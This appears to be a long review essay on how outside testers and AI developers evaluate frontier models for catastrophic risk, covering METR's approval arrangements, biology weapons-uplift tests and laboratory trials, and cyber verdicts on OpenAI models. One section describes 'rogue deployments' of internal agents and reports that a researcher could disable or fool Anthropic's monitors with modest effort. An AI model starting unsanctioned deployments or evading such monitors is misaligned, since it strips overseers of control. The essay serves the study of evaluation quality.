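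METR used the same evaluation to project how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models might grow. Its worst-case figure was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, still below the level at which it would expect catastrophic risk from AI research automation or from models that spread on their own. A forecast like this gives testers some protection against short testing windows, because they only have to check whether the next model fits the trend. METR's estimates for Sol in June 2026 varied too widely to settle whether OpenAI's models had stayed within the projected range.

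### Who approves the report

METR tested Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's summary before it could be published. METR says both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information rather than for conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It can freely publish any part of the summary that depends only on information that is now public.

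The right to approve still matters because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's conclusion that Sol was not Critical relied partly on non-public benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If the same scores had led METR to the opposite view, it would have needed OpenAI's permission to explain why. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

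Nothing suggests that OpenAI used this power, but readers see only the reports that are published. If a company blocks one report in ten, the other nine may all be accurate and still give too favourable an impression of its models.

Anthropic's terms are different. METR drafts a summary, Anthropic may "review and edit the text", and METR approves the version that goes into the system card. METR can refuse approval, which protects it from being credited with statements it doesn't accept. But readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

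METR depends on AI companies mostly because they decide who gets to see unreleased models, and a tester that publishes a harsh report might not be invited back. Financial dependence is less of a concern. METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no payment from AI companies and does not accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide.

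A tester can avoid this by working without the developer. METR lists 15 model evaluations and marks 12 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR needed nobody's approval to publish them, but testing without the developer generally means waiting until after release, when the result can no longer affect the decision to release the model.

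### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried an arrangement that did not depend on a release date. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than one model. It examines whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This risk begins when a company starts using a model internally, which may be well before the public hears of it.

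Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public version after the companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose. In a separate collaboration, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring software, and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this, and Charnock and colleagues' scale, which mainly concerns models, does not clearly cover this kind of testing.

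METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the broader evidence let METR bound the risk without the caveats earlier projects needed. This is a clear improvement on o1-preview and Mythos 5, where testing alone gave METR no upper bound. The monitoring evidence also made the argument less dependent on elicitation, because an agent more capable than its scores suggest still has to avoid being caught.

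The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them. But any of them could have left the project without explanation before approving the use of its information. They could also redact or anonymise details, which METR disclosed in the report only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it wanted to preserve its working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. They therefore had less control over METR's conclusions than OpenAI had over the Sol summary, but they could still affect which evidence reached the public.

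Periodic assessments also leave gaps. Sol and Mythos 5 both came out between METR's first round and its next, which ran from August to October 2026. The first report dealt with loss of control, so it could not replace tests of whether a new model helps people make weapons or break into computers.

By November 2026, METR was using the two kinds of assessment together. Its pre-release summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains observations from 23 September, based on interface access to an early snapshot and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR referred readers to its October assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information, for its broader view of automation at the company.

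## What biology test scores show about weapons risk

Even with unlimited time and full access, testers cannot have someone try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. They use safe substitutes, mostly written questions about laboratory work, so a verdict on weapons risk depends on how well the model's answers predict what someone could do in a laboratory. Some critics of this inference think developers explained away high scores, while others think high scores prove very little.

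### OpenAI's claim about o1-preview

In September 2024, OpenAI rated o1-preview a medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a month after rating GPT-4o low. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, a medium-risk model gave meaningfully better help to experts who wanted to create a known threat. A high-risk model gave that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology. OpenAI reported that o1-preview helped trained experts plan an attack significantly more than Google search did. It also said that the model could not give novices that kind of help, because making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

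The claim about novices mattered because a high rating would have barred OpenAI from releasing the model until safeguards had brought the risk back to medium, while a medium rating required no special measures. OpenAI was developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but released o1-preview before finishing the test. In the meantime, it relied on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

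Luca Righetti analysed the three tests soon after the release, while working at Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of them. Righetti considered whether each test worked as a rule-out evaluation, which required that the test be clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and that o1-preview had clearly failed it.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Clear failure? |
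|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | About 79%, with web search | Plausibly | No |
| Tacit knowledge | 69% | Not given | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39% | 60%, with DNA software | No | Below experts, above guessing |

Righetti thought finding the errors in ProtocolQA was fairly easy compared with real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence for OpenAI. But o1-preview did not fail. OpenAI's chart showed 74.5% for a near-final version, with a note that the final model had reached 81%. OpenAI did not mention that experts using Google had scored about 79% when the test's makers tested them. On BioLP-bench, a similar test, o1-preview scored 36% against an estimated 38% for people with biology training, so its ProtocolQA score was probably not a quirk of one set of questions.

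The tacit knowledge test covers details that published papers often leave out and that people outside the field are unlikely to know. The near-final version of o1-preview scored 69.1%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no expert score, so readers could not tell whether 69% was a pass. If some questions were faulty, 69% might have been close to the best possible score. In GPQA, a well-known graduate-level science test, only 74% of questions have undisputed answers. OpenAI later set a threshold of 80% for its multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. If the 2024 questions were comparable, o1-preview fell about 11 points short, which would give the company some support, but OpenAI made no such comparison at the time.

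Cloning Scenarios, which asks about plans for joining and copying pieces of DNA, is the only one of the three tests on which experts clearly did better. Experts spend 10 to 60 minutes on each question, use specialised software and get 60% right. The near-final o1-preview got 39.4%, about halfway between the experts and the 20% expected from guessing. With only 41 questions, the 95% interval around that score is wide, from roughly 24% to 54%, but it is still below the experts' score, so the gap is probably real. However, the gap is weak evidence of how much the model could help novices. FutureHouse, the research organisation that made the test, wanted to know whether models could assist professional biologists with new research. A model might fail at that and still be able to guide a beginner through a simpler procedure.

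The setup may also have lowered the score. The model had to solve each problem in one go and without the experts' software, whereas a novice could work through it with the model step by step. The evidence for this objection is mixed. In a pilot study published a month after OpenAI's report, the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software and other tools. The models did better on another biology task, but the tools had no clear effect on the cloning test, where some models did slightly worse with them. But an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 50% on the cloning questions, which suggests that o1-preview could have done better too.

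Righetti also argued that a person and a model together may do better than the model alone. When OpenAI tested long written answers about biological threats, novices scored 20% to 30% with the internet and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o's help, while GPT-4o alone seemed to score about zero. This example is weaker than it looks because the zero may reflect refusals, as it did for gpt-oss on long-form questions a year later, or a change in the questions or scoring.

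Righetti concluded that readers could not tell from these tests whether o1-preview deserved a high rating, and that OpenAI might not be able to either. The tests support that conclusion. Anthropic had been more open about a similar uncertainty with Claude 3. The model had triggered none of the company's hard tests for weapons-related abilities, but Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months.

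### Expert-level scores in spring 2025

By the spring of 2025, the best models matched or beat experts on most published biology tests, and developers could rarely point to a clear failure. For Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biology testing in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Four of the developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not disclosed whether they had run such tests. Among the others, Anthropic had reported the most, with ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

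Ho and Berg found that models had saturated nearly all of the public question sets. They considered a low score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they thought a high score was highly ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of real laboratory work. ProtocolQA, for example, uses public procedures with artificial errors inserted. A real attacker could look up the correct version, so even a perfect score may not matter much.

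The companies' verdicts did not reflect this ambiguity. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but Stein-Perlman complains in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that it did not explain how it knew o3 could not yet do so. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely help with the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts, but the only results it published were scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

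Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added the missing human scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a wider audit of biology reporting. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One comparison favored Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. The published scores are evidence against Google's conclusion, though it could still be correct if the company's unpublished testing was convincing.

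Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern. Stein-Perlman replied that the company mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it released at the same time, but a weaker model can still be dangerous.

Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds absurd, and Ho and Berg's analysis shows that one of them may have been impossible to reach. In an experiment on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic set the level of concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so someone with a model would have had to score 125%. If scores stop at 100%, even a perfect plan would score only four times as high. Anthropic did not state the maximum score, so the scale may have gone higher.

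Anthropic also reused a test it had dismissed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that its version of LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the test's threshold but did not mention the earlier statement. Anthropic should have explained this result, because a saturated test does not become useful again when a newer model takes it.

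### The same virology test in a harder format

A test's format can hide the difference between two models. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. Reed and colleagues point out that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% when SecureBio later tested them in the format it recommends, which requires picking every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

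The formats can give such different results because the harder one counts a question as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If someone judges each of *n* statements correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is *q*^*n*. With five statements, a score of 35% corresponds to judging 81% of them correctly, o3's 44% corresponds to 85%, and the expert virologists' average of 22.1% corresponds to 74%. By this calculation, o3 scores twice as high as the experts on whole questions but only about 15% higher on individual statements. Guessing also helps much less in the harder format, where a random answer is right one time in 32 instead of one time in five.

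Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score a model could realistically reach in the easier format. Part of the change could instead be due to OpenAI's use of an early variant with slightly different questions. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report on o3, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But the flat score was misleading when OpenAI had to decide whether o3 had crossed the High threshold.

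Anthropic's Claude 4 report called the test "saturated" because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Each side was right about one use of the test. A score above the expert baseline can't show that a model lacks the experts' knowledge, but scores this far below 100% can still be used to compare models.

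### Precautionary ratings at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 could do this. Ho and Berg quote the company as calling the step "precautionary and provisional", because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk as it had for every earlier model.

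Ho and Berg largely agreed with this precautionary classification. They did not think the tests were strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought the risk was plausible enough to justify the protections.

OpenAI did the same a few months later. It had placed o3 below High under its revised policy of April 2025. On 18 June, it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High, and by August it was treating ChatGPT Agent as High. The definition of High still concerned help for novices with basic training, so the change probably reflected more capable models and less tolerance for doubt rather than a lower threshold.

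OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse. It argued that waiting for an attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable. It had already added early versions of its planned safeguards to o3. These would have reduced the harm if its assessment of that model was wrong.

GPT-5.5's scores on SecureBio's tests in April 2026 left little doubt that OpenAI's best models had the relevant knowledge. The tests could not show whether this knowledge would make a novice dangerous.

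### The argument that the danger is unproven

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that the evidence that language models raise the risk of a biological attack was weak. An attacker has to complete several steps, including obtaining materials, producing the agent in a laboratory and releasing it. Language models mostly help with finding information and planning, which come early. Peppin and colleagues, who included staff of the model developers Cohere and Mistral, knew of no study that linked better access to information with success in the later steps.

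One review examined four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. In the earliest, students used chatbots to gather information, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study of 45 people and an OpenAI study of 100 included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for those with a model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for readers to tell whether it was statistically significant. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

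Peppin and colleagues concluded that current language models did not pose an immediate risk. The studies don't fully support this, because a small study can easily miss a real effect and these tested models from 2024 or earlier. But the criticism of the evidence is fair, and it also applies to developers. OpenAI had defended o1-preview's medium rating by saying that a model cannot replace hands-on skill, without a laboratory result to support this. Peppin and colleagues also wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk altogether, and recommended studying the whole chain.

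Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for hands-on skill provides. Ho and Berg noted that virologists consider such skill important but don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. They added that many people already have such access. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, drew on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists to argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills. If so, relying on inexperience for protection is a considerable risk. But their argument does not show how much a model helps an inexperienced person acquire those skills, which can only be measured by an experiment with people in a laboratory.

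### Randomised trials in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study that Los Alamos published in December 2025, 15 months after the release of o1-preview. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a three-day task. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

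Even if o1 had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably blurred the comparison. They reported that three people in the internet group succeeded within two attempts, but the individual results they described add up to only two. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study too small for statistically significant results. It was still useful for showing how models fail in practice. An earlier version of ChatGPT the researchers tried kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

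*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, held in the summer of 2025. Righetti, by then at METR, was one of the paper's senior authors. Active Site, a nonprofit research group, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet together with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to do the tasks.

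The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters included specialists in biosecurity and virology, and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

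| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues later calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if models had tripled them.

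Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. People with models did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

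OpenAI's High threshold refers to "meaningful" uplift without giving a figure, so whether such a benefit should concern a developer depends on how much uplift counts as meaningful. The Active Site result would be reassuring if the threshold were the fivefold improvement in Anthropic's planning experiment, though the tasks were very different. If any real improvement counted, the trial would leave the question open.

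The trial also differs from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into tasks. But the participants had only eight weeks, and many used the models poorly. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, although models can examine photographs of an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

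The forecasters treated the result as modest evidence. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if, in a future trial, 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without.

Experiments done entirely on computers have produced very different results. For example, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything they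 could out of the models.

Only ten people in this study answered the written questions, and the participants knew which group they were in. The tasks came largely from tests that developers use, including the virology test, so the result mainly shows that a novice with a good model can do well on those tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical experiments.

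### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The Active Site result seemed to support the view that a lack of hands-on skill stops novices. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered a different explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection. This step takes no manual skill, and a model should be able to help with it.

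Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that 27 of the other 31 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four used the wrong method. The original records made the failures look like failures at the laboratory bench, because they listed 56 of the 60 as having requested the correct materials. Many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct.

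Bad advice therefore explains part of the low success rate. The hands-on work was also difficult, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 41% success rate covers only people who had models, so it doesn't show how they would have compared with the internet group if they had received better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. They predict, plausibly, that future trials will find more uplift.

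### Written tests between trials

Laboratory trials provide better evidence than question tests, but they are slow. METR (2026) published lessons from the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR says finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the best biology question sets are expensive too, at an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using question tests to check each new model in between.

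A company that followed this schedule would sometimes release a model and learn only months later that it needed stronger safeguards. METR accepts this for models that a developer can still restrict after release, if misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The schedule would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can take those back. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

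SecureBio, which builds such tests, defends them in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* as a middle tier of evidence, stronger than theoretical arguments but weaker than laboratory trials. Actual attacks or near misses would be the strongest evidence. SecureBio compares written tests to laboratory experiments on a new drug before trials in patients. The tests cost far less than laboratory trials, and developers can repeat them on every model. SecureBio also thinks low scores can help rule out a danger, but warns that wrongly ruling one out does far more harm than a false alarm.

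The most promising part of the proposal is using trials to find out which tests predict success in the laboratory. If novices fail because a model gives bad advice on a particular step, researchers can write questions about that step and test every new model on them. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues provides material for this. But to show that a test predicts uplift, researchers need several trials with different amounts of uplift, and by SecureBio's own count only the Active Site trial has been large enough. Until there are more, researchers won't know what score on a written test corresponds to a real increase in danger.

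Both laboratory trials also recruited only novices, so they provide no direct evidence about how much AI helps experts, which OpenAI's Critical threshold covers. METR expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. No such laboratory trial had been published when OpenAI surveyed outside experts to help set its Critical cutoffs for Astra.

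## Cyber capability verdicts and what models did after release

Outsiders can check a cyber verdict more easily than a biology verdict, because anyone may legally test a released model on their own software. Within weeks of two OpenAI releases in 2025, security specialists reported results that seemed to show much greater capability than the company's verdict had indicated. Whether these results show the verdict was wrong depends on what OpenAI had said the model could not do.

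### What counts as dangerous

OpenAI defines its thresholds in the most detail. Under the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

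OpenAI studied past incidents in which the kinds of operation it describes under High caused severe harm. It found that each incident had required three skills, and it uses a different test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | What counts as success | Main limits, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level CTFs | pass@12, from 16 runs | Isolated skills, attack paths fixed in advance |
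| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, with real flaws in web applications | Average over three runs | Covers only web applications |
| Completing a whole operation | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks | At least one success in 16 runs | No active defenders, less clutter than a real network |

OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so a low score on any one can rule that rating out. This makes the verdict sensitive to under-elicitation. If a model with truly High capability had a 10% chance of scoring too low on each test, independently of the others, it would fail at least one about 27% of the time.

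The scoring rules also differ in strictness. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts would score 5% on CVE-Bench, but it would have a 56% chance of passing a network scenario, because one success in 16 attempts is enough.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were less explicit in their reports from the first half of 2025. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman writes that Anthropic called two groups of simulated-network challenges its "key indicators for catastrophic risk" but was very unclear about how the scores led to its verdict. Google DeepMind, by the same account, reported scores low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous but did not state its thresholds.

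### Strong scores and no failing score

Stein-Perlman's complaint about OpenAI is more serious, because its models' scores were not low. OpenAI concluded that its early 2025 models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level CTFs and could not solve realistic network scenarios unless OpenAI gave them code for the solution. But Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for writing research reports, solved 70% of the professional CTFs without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.

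Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 has a similar gap. Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none. On the three larger simulated networks, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already beaten two of them. Opus 4 may have beaten all three, but Anthropic still ruled out dangerous capabilities.

The complaint about the missing number is correct, but Deep Research's 70% may be less alarming than it looks. In July 2025 OpenAI rebuilt its set of CTFs, adding newer challenges and removing some that were trivial or "failed to test meaningful cyber capabilities". If Deep Research earned many of its points on the removed challenges, its score was weak evidence of danger. But readers of OpenAI's report in June could not have known about the problems with these challenges, and OpenAI had already used the old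 set to reach its verdicts.

### o3 and a flaw in the Linux kernel

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after its Safety Advisory Group had determined that the model did not reach High in cybersecurity. A month later, security researcher Sean Heelan announced that o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Heelan explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that the flaw was in ksmbd, a component for sharing files over a network. He used no scaffold or tools, only repeated requests to the model.

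Heelan first tested whether o3 could find a different flaw in ksmbd, one he had already found himself. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code and ran the same request 100 times. It found the flaw in eight runs and reported no flaw in another 66, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. (These add up to 102, so either one figure is slightly off or some runs were counted in two groups.) When he gave o3 about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. He came across the new flaw while reading the other reports from that experiment.

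Repeated runs make an 8% success rate less of an obstacle. If the runs are independent, ten of them have a 57% chance of finding the flaw and 28 have a 90% chance. The false positives are a bigger problem. In the smaller experiment o3 produced about three and a half false reports for each correct one, and Heelan put the ratio at about 50 to one in the larger experiment. o3's reports were written arguments about the code, so an attacker can't verify them by checking whether a program crashes and needs someone who knows the kernel well enough to judge them.

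Heelan also used his expertise to choose the component, explain how it worked and tell o3 what type of flaw to look for. In the first experiment, he already knew the flaw and included just enough of the surrounding code to make it visible. He could not have done that for the new flaw, which he didn't know existed, so its discovery is more impressive than the eight successes.

Heelan's result doesn't show that OpenAI's verdict was wrong. The High threshold requires a model to automate both discovery and exploitation. o3 described a flaw but did not build a working attack, and an expert had to set up the search and pick out the correct report. A High model is supposed to remove bottlenecks such as the need for expert skill. Heelan concluded that o3 would make expert researchers much more productive rather than replace them.

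That conclusion leaves one way to argue against the verdict. Under OpenAI's definition, removing bottlenecks *includes* the two forms of automation, so a model might qualify in some other way, for example by letting each expert do several times as much. Heelan's results don't measure such a gain, but they do include one striking example. Heelan had proposed a simple repair for the known flaw, and some of o3's reports included the correct observation that it would not work.

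The discovery is stronger evidence that the tests were inadequate than that the verdict was wrong. Someone solving a CTF knows there is a flaw to find, but Heelan's model had to decide whether there was one at all, in real code that other people had already examined. Neither of the reasons OpenAI gave for its verdicts concerned this ability.

Heelan also compared o3 with two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the known flaw in three of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. He described o3 as two to three times better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but if the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large in o3's favour about one time in nine.

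### GPT-5 in OpenAI's and Irregular's tests

The dispute over GPT-5 is about scaffolds. OpenAI again concluded in its *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) that its models were below High. It reported that the main reasoning version of GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 on CTFs and simulated networks. GPT-5 had 30 attempts at each of the five network scenarios and solved none without hints.

The same results suggest that the full model was under-elicited. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version, solved one of the scenarios twice. With hints it solved four of the five, including one that no earlier model had solved, while the full model solved two. OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model typically finished sooner. A scaffold that told it to continue might have corrected this. OpenAI did add, as it usually does, that its CTF scores were probably lower bounds.

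The security company Irregular tested GPT-5 at OpenAI's request and gave it 50 turns per challenge. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and did not automate operations against reasonably hardened targets.

Four hard challenges are too few to rule out much. A model able to solve half of all such challenges would fail all four about 6% of the time if they were chosen at random. The 50-turn limit may also have mattered. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex half a year later, it allowed up to 1,000 turns and restarted the model when it gave up. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes moments when GPT-5 identified the right approach but did not follow it, sometimes because it did not believe the approach would work. Better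 supporting software might prevent some of these failures.

### XBOW's claim that GPT-5 doubled its agent's performance

XBOW sells an autonomous agent that looks for security flaws in customers' systems, and on 15 August it published the results of running the agent on GPT-5. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) compared the GPT-5 version with the company's previous best, which used a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

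| Measure | Agent with Sonnet and Gemini | Agent with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other agent's findings that it made in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives for one type of file flaw | 18% | 0% |
| Live targets hacked in the same limited time | Baseline | Nearly twice as many |

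The "doubling" in the title refers to a change of model inside XBOW's agent. De Moor and Ziegler did not run GPT-5 with and without their software on the same tasks, so their figures don't measure how much OpenAI's setup had missed. XBOW also has a commercial interest in the result, because the post credits its platform with bringing out abilities that OpenAI's tests had not shown. XBOW used its own benchmark and checked each exploit with its own software, which wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's findings.

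Irregular's results partly corroborate XBOW's. GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed, and did better on those that both could solve. XBOW also got poor results from o3. Both companies found GPT-5 better than o3, whereas OpenAI had found them about equal. Irregular found a much smaller improvement than XBOW did. Irregular worked for OpenAI, but it had no platform to promote with GPT-5's score.

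De Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment. They point out that the help GPT-5 needed to do well could come from software instead of a person. This matters for the verdict because an expert like Heelan can work on only a few targets at once, but an attacker who has built or stolen a good scaffold can run it on thousands. A verdict about what a model makes possible should therefore allow for the scaffolds that attackers could plausibly have.

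XBOW's scaffold would be hard to copy. The company's engineers and security specialists designed tools for language models to use, agents that each specialised in one type of flaw, and a coordinator that selected what to examine next. A well-funded criminal group or a government could perhaps build something similar, but most attackers could not.

The results on live targets come closest to meeting the High threshold, because the agent both found flaws and exploited them. But if this had been enough for High, the older agent with Sonnet and Gemini would also have been a serious candidate, since it hacked more than half as many targets. Most of the flaws XBOW lists are of kinds found in web applications, and OpenAI later described such flaws as less relevant to real operations than flaws in operating systems. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5 is therefore defensible, but its finding that GPT-5 was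 about as good as o3 does not reliably show what either model could do in someone else's software.

### From 27% to a High rating

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that CTF performance had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would now plan as though each new model could reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) adds that OpenAI saw the gains particularly in how long models could work without help.

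The 76% score came from a later model, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5, but it shows that a wide margin may close quickly. If OpenAI had relied on GPT-5 scoring 43 points below a CTF threshold of, say, 70%, that margin would have lasted three months.

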